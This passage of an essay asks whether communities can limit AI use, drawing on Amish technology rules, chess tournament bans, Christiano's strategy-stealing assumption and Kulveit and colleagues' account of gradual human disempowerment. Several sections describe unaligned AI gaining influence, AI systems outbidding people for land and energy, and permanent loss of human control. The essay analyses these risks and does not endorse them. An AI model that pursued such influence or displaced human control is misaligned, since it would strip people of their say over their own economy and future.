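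Wetmore describes a rule that applies only on certain occasions. Many American families ban phones from the dinner table. Everyone there can see who breaks the rule, and nobody has to monitor phone use elsewhere. A congregation or a company could hold certain meetings without AI. This would get people to talk to one another, but it could not ensure that they had formed their own opinions beforehand.

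### A shared aim and a vow

Leon, the Amish bishop with the furniture shop, told Ems that "No" should be the first word a child learns. Members of his church grow up with this idea before they take the baptismal vow. They also get a great deal in return. Shortly before one of Ems's visits, a building that housed one of Amos's businesses burned down, and within days fellow church members had helped him put up a new one.

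Few groups that want to limit AI can ask as much of their members as the Amish do, or give them as much. The forum post *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* is by someone who admires the Amish approach but would not want to be Amish. The writer tried to keep a ten o'clock bedtime and failed "horribly", because the events they went to often lasted until midnight or later. They add that some people do better with structure and others with flexibility, which makes it hard for a group to settle on any rule. Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, an essay for fellow scientists, that a person under real economic pressure would need "an extreme ideological commitment" to refuse AI.

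Partial delegation requires less commitment than refusal, and a group may need to agree on only one thing. Chess players train with programs that can beat any human champion, but forbid their use during tournament games. The players may disagree about religion and how to bring up children, but nearly all of them want a game to test the players. Anyone who enters a tournament accepts the rule. Some players cheat anyway, but organisers can expel them without needing their families to shun them.

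A narrow aim justifies only narrow limits. Old Order members share an aim that covers most of life, so they can object to a chatbot because it might replace a visit, weaken a father's authority or make its user proud. Colleagues who agree only that doctors should be able to diagnose without help have no shared reason to limit AI to protect anything else. If they later noticed that they had stopped eating lunch together, they would have to agree that this mattered before they could limit AI because of it.

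Unlike people in most trades, professional chess players also lose no income by leaving the computer out of the game, because spectators want to watch people play.

### Earning a living without it

Amos told Ems that if customers cannot reach him at once, "they'll go somewhere else". One of the five men in her first study managed without a mobile phone because local dealerships sent him more than enough work repairing motors for recreational vehicles. A furniture maker or a builder could not count on other businesses to send him customers.

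The churches usually found a way to allow tools that their members' competitors depended on, so members seldom had to find out how much they would lose by refusing them. According to Wetmore, Amish carpentry shops could not compete once other shops became more industrialised, so Amish communities slowly introduced power tools. They later made similar concessions over telephones for builders and computers for tracking stock. The Old Order cases are therefore good evidence that people can earn a living without owning a car or having an electrical socket in the kitchen, but weak evidence that a business can refuse a tool its competitors depend on.

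People who decline AI may face more pressure to adopt it than those who declined the telephone. A telephone helped a cabinetmaker get orders, but he still had to make the cabinets. Harding quotes Bill Gates as saying that unless people massively slow AI down or stop it, robots will build houses, grow food and perform surgery, and most goods and services will not need human labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms may have to give AI more authority well before robots can do all this. A company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power and run it day and night, so a competitor that keeps people in close control of every decision could become too slow and expensive to survive.

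A shop that refuses AI will probably lose orders first to people who use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. This is some comfort to a worker who fears replacement, but less to a shop owner, whose competitor only needs employees who get more done with AI than without it.

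How much a group loses also depends on which tasks it keeps for people. An Amish furniture shop that uses a chatbot to chase late payments but keeps design and joinery for people may lose very little, especially if its customers want furniture that people made. An accountancy firm that did all its calculations by hand would lose most of its clients. A group can usually reserve work for people if customers value it because a person does it, but will struggle to do so if they care only about the result.

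### The strategy-stealing assumption

A group might earn enough to live on and still lose influence to groups that delegate more to AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) set out a condition under which people who use AI would keep their influence. The name comes from an argument about games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, because an extra move never hurts a player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

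Christiano applies the idea to competition with unaligned AI, which pursues aims that people do not share. He supposes that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could copy it and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or knowledge, which its owner can later use for any purpose. To copy the strategy, the people would need an AI that is just as capable but does what they want. If the unaligned AI grew rich by running factories day and night, theirs could do the same. People who started with most of the world's resources would then keep most of the influence.

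Christiano offered this as an assumption to reason from, not as something he had proved. If a group refuses to delegate, it fails for that group at once, because the group has given up moves that its competitors can still make. Suppose ten groups are equally rich. Nine let AI run their businesses and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the tenth keeps human managers and grows by 3 per cent. After 20 years, the tenth group's share of the total is:

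1.03^20 ÷ (1.03^20 + 9 × 1.10^20) ≈ 0.03

The tenth group is 80 per cent richer than when it started, but its share has fallen from 10 per cent to 3. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. People in this position may live well and still have less and less say in what the economy produces.

An Old Order church might not mind the nine other groups being richer, because its members expect to remain a small minority and do not want to direct the world's future. They would mind if those groups began bidding against them for farmland.

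A group that delegates only some of its tasks loses much less than this if it chooses carefully which ones to reserve, because only some tasks bring in money or power. The medical practice can keep AI out of conversations about grief without losing any influence, but a drug company that kept AI out of its research would soon fall behind.

Even people who delegate may lose ground if they insist on staying in charge. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will also respect mistaken ones, which a rival AI can exploit. The owner may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because he doesn't understand it. Christiano replied that an owner would not have to direct each step, and could give an instruction closer to "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". This might keep the owner competitive, but it would not help a group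 that wants its members to keep making decisions themselves. A father who hands the family business to an AI on these terms still owns it, but his children will not learn to run it by working beside him.

Christiano was less worried about people who opt out of the competition than about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". A group that opts out loses influence gradually, but it can change its mind, and it avoids the risk of permanently losing control of everything it would have handed to the wrong AI.

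### When other people's choices arrive anyway

The Old Order churches never fully escaped the effects of other people's technology. Their horses wore out on hard roads built for cars, and their suppliers stopped printing catalogues. Leon's church began to allow photographs on identity documents once its members needed a passport to travel to Canada. Businessmen in Ems's study relied on young people or outsiders to do their banking and file their taxes online.

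These go-betweens kept the computer at a distance, but AI may make them a less effective limit. An accountant can pass a client's questions to a chatbot. A self-driving taxi would take a teenager to town with no driver to notice where he went. The Amish rules on cars and telephones relied on outsiders doing these jobs themselves.

The disadvantages of refusing AI also grow as other people adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of more conversation and entertainment, people who avoid it will find it harder to take part. They think some parts of cultural life may eventually require an AI, much as people already need a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

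Williams compares AI to the enclosure of common land in England, mostly between about 1600 and 1800. Villagers had rights to graze animals and collect firewood on land that belonged to a local lord, until wealthy landowners turned it into private property. Villagers who had no interest in the new system lost the pasture anyway. Williams regards the scientific literature as a similar shared resource. He argues that AI companies are turning it into private wealth, and that a flood of poor AI-generated work, or "slop spam", undermines the community that maintains it. A scientist who never uses a chatbot may still have to review papers by people who do.

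Williams acknowledges that villagers were desperately poor before enclosure and that some communities agreed to it in the hope of becoming richer, which occasionally happened. He also cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared resources that survived. Their users controlled who could take part and made their own rules. A scientific journal could try this by limiting how many papers each author may submit, which would protect its reviewers' time even if every author kept using AI.

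A church or a journal cannot protect itself so easily from changes in land prices or government. The Old Order churches live under a government that tolerates them and buy rides, fuel and other services from outsiders. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any group can count on such conditions lasting. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

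The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, which makes it easier to replace more of them. In the most extreme case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A farmer who had never used AI could then be unable to afford a farm.

This is a forecast, and some of the history Kulveit and colleagues cite is evidence against it. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through many waves of new machines. They answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may take over nearly all of them. Voters could respond by having the government tax AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who depend on the government for their income have less influence over it than people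 whose taxes pay for it. That may be too gloomy, since pensioners in many countries depend on government payments and politicians are careful not to offend them. But pensioners vote alongside working relatives, and no country has tried to run a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

Lost influence may also be recoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human control, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. This gives a group a reason to have people keep doing some work even if AI does it better. Doctors who can still diagnose without help could take over from the AI if patients stopped trusting it. A few such doctors could not staff a country's hospitals, but they could train others.

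### Households, firms and states

A household comes closest to the conditions under which the Old Order churches make their rules. Its members see one another every day, face no outside competition over how they eat dinner, and can change a rule by talking about it. The forum post on Amish norms recommends starting with households and small organisations, and choosing rules that work without anyone else's cooperation, such as turning off the household internet at ten in the evening. But a household cannot protect anything that depends on other households. A family that stops asking a chatbot for recipes and rings a grandmother instead cannot make her other grandchildren do the same.

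A firm can bind its staff by contract and inspect the accounts it provides, but it has competitors. A rival without the medical practice's rule about unaided diagnosis can use the time it saves to see more patients. If every practice followed the rule, none would lose patients to another because of it. Rules that protect a skill may therefore work better across a profession than within a single firm. Medical examiners could require every new doctor to pass a test without AI. The Groffdale Mennonites benefit similarly from having one conference for congregations in nine states, because members who farm on steel wheels do not have to compete with fellow members on rubber tyres.

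A national government can make rules for a whole industry, which can stop firms from undercutting one another by dropping their limits. Gates told the podcast Decoder that once several companies are competing, responsibility for AI has to pass from them to the government. However, a law also binds people who have made no vow and do not share its aim, and leaving a country may be much harder for them than leaving an employer. They have a stronger claim to be consulted than someone who chose to join a church or a company.

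States also have competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that hand more of this work to AI. The strategy-stealing assumption matters more for a state than for a church, because a country that lets its relative power shrink may lose the ability to defend its choices, including the choice to keep some work for people. An Amish settlement can let its share of the world's wealth shrink and still live as it wants, provided it can buy land.

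How much a state would lose by restricting AI again depends on which work it reserves for people. Reserving jury service and childcare is unlikely to make a country lose a war. A country that kept AI out of weapons research would probably need its rivals to do the same, and each would have to check on the others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. A government could try to do this at home by requiring companies to report, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether people or AI make the decisions in a foreign weapons laboratory.
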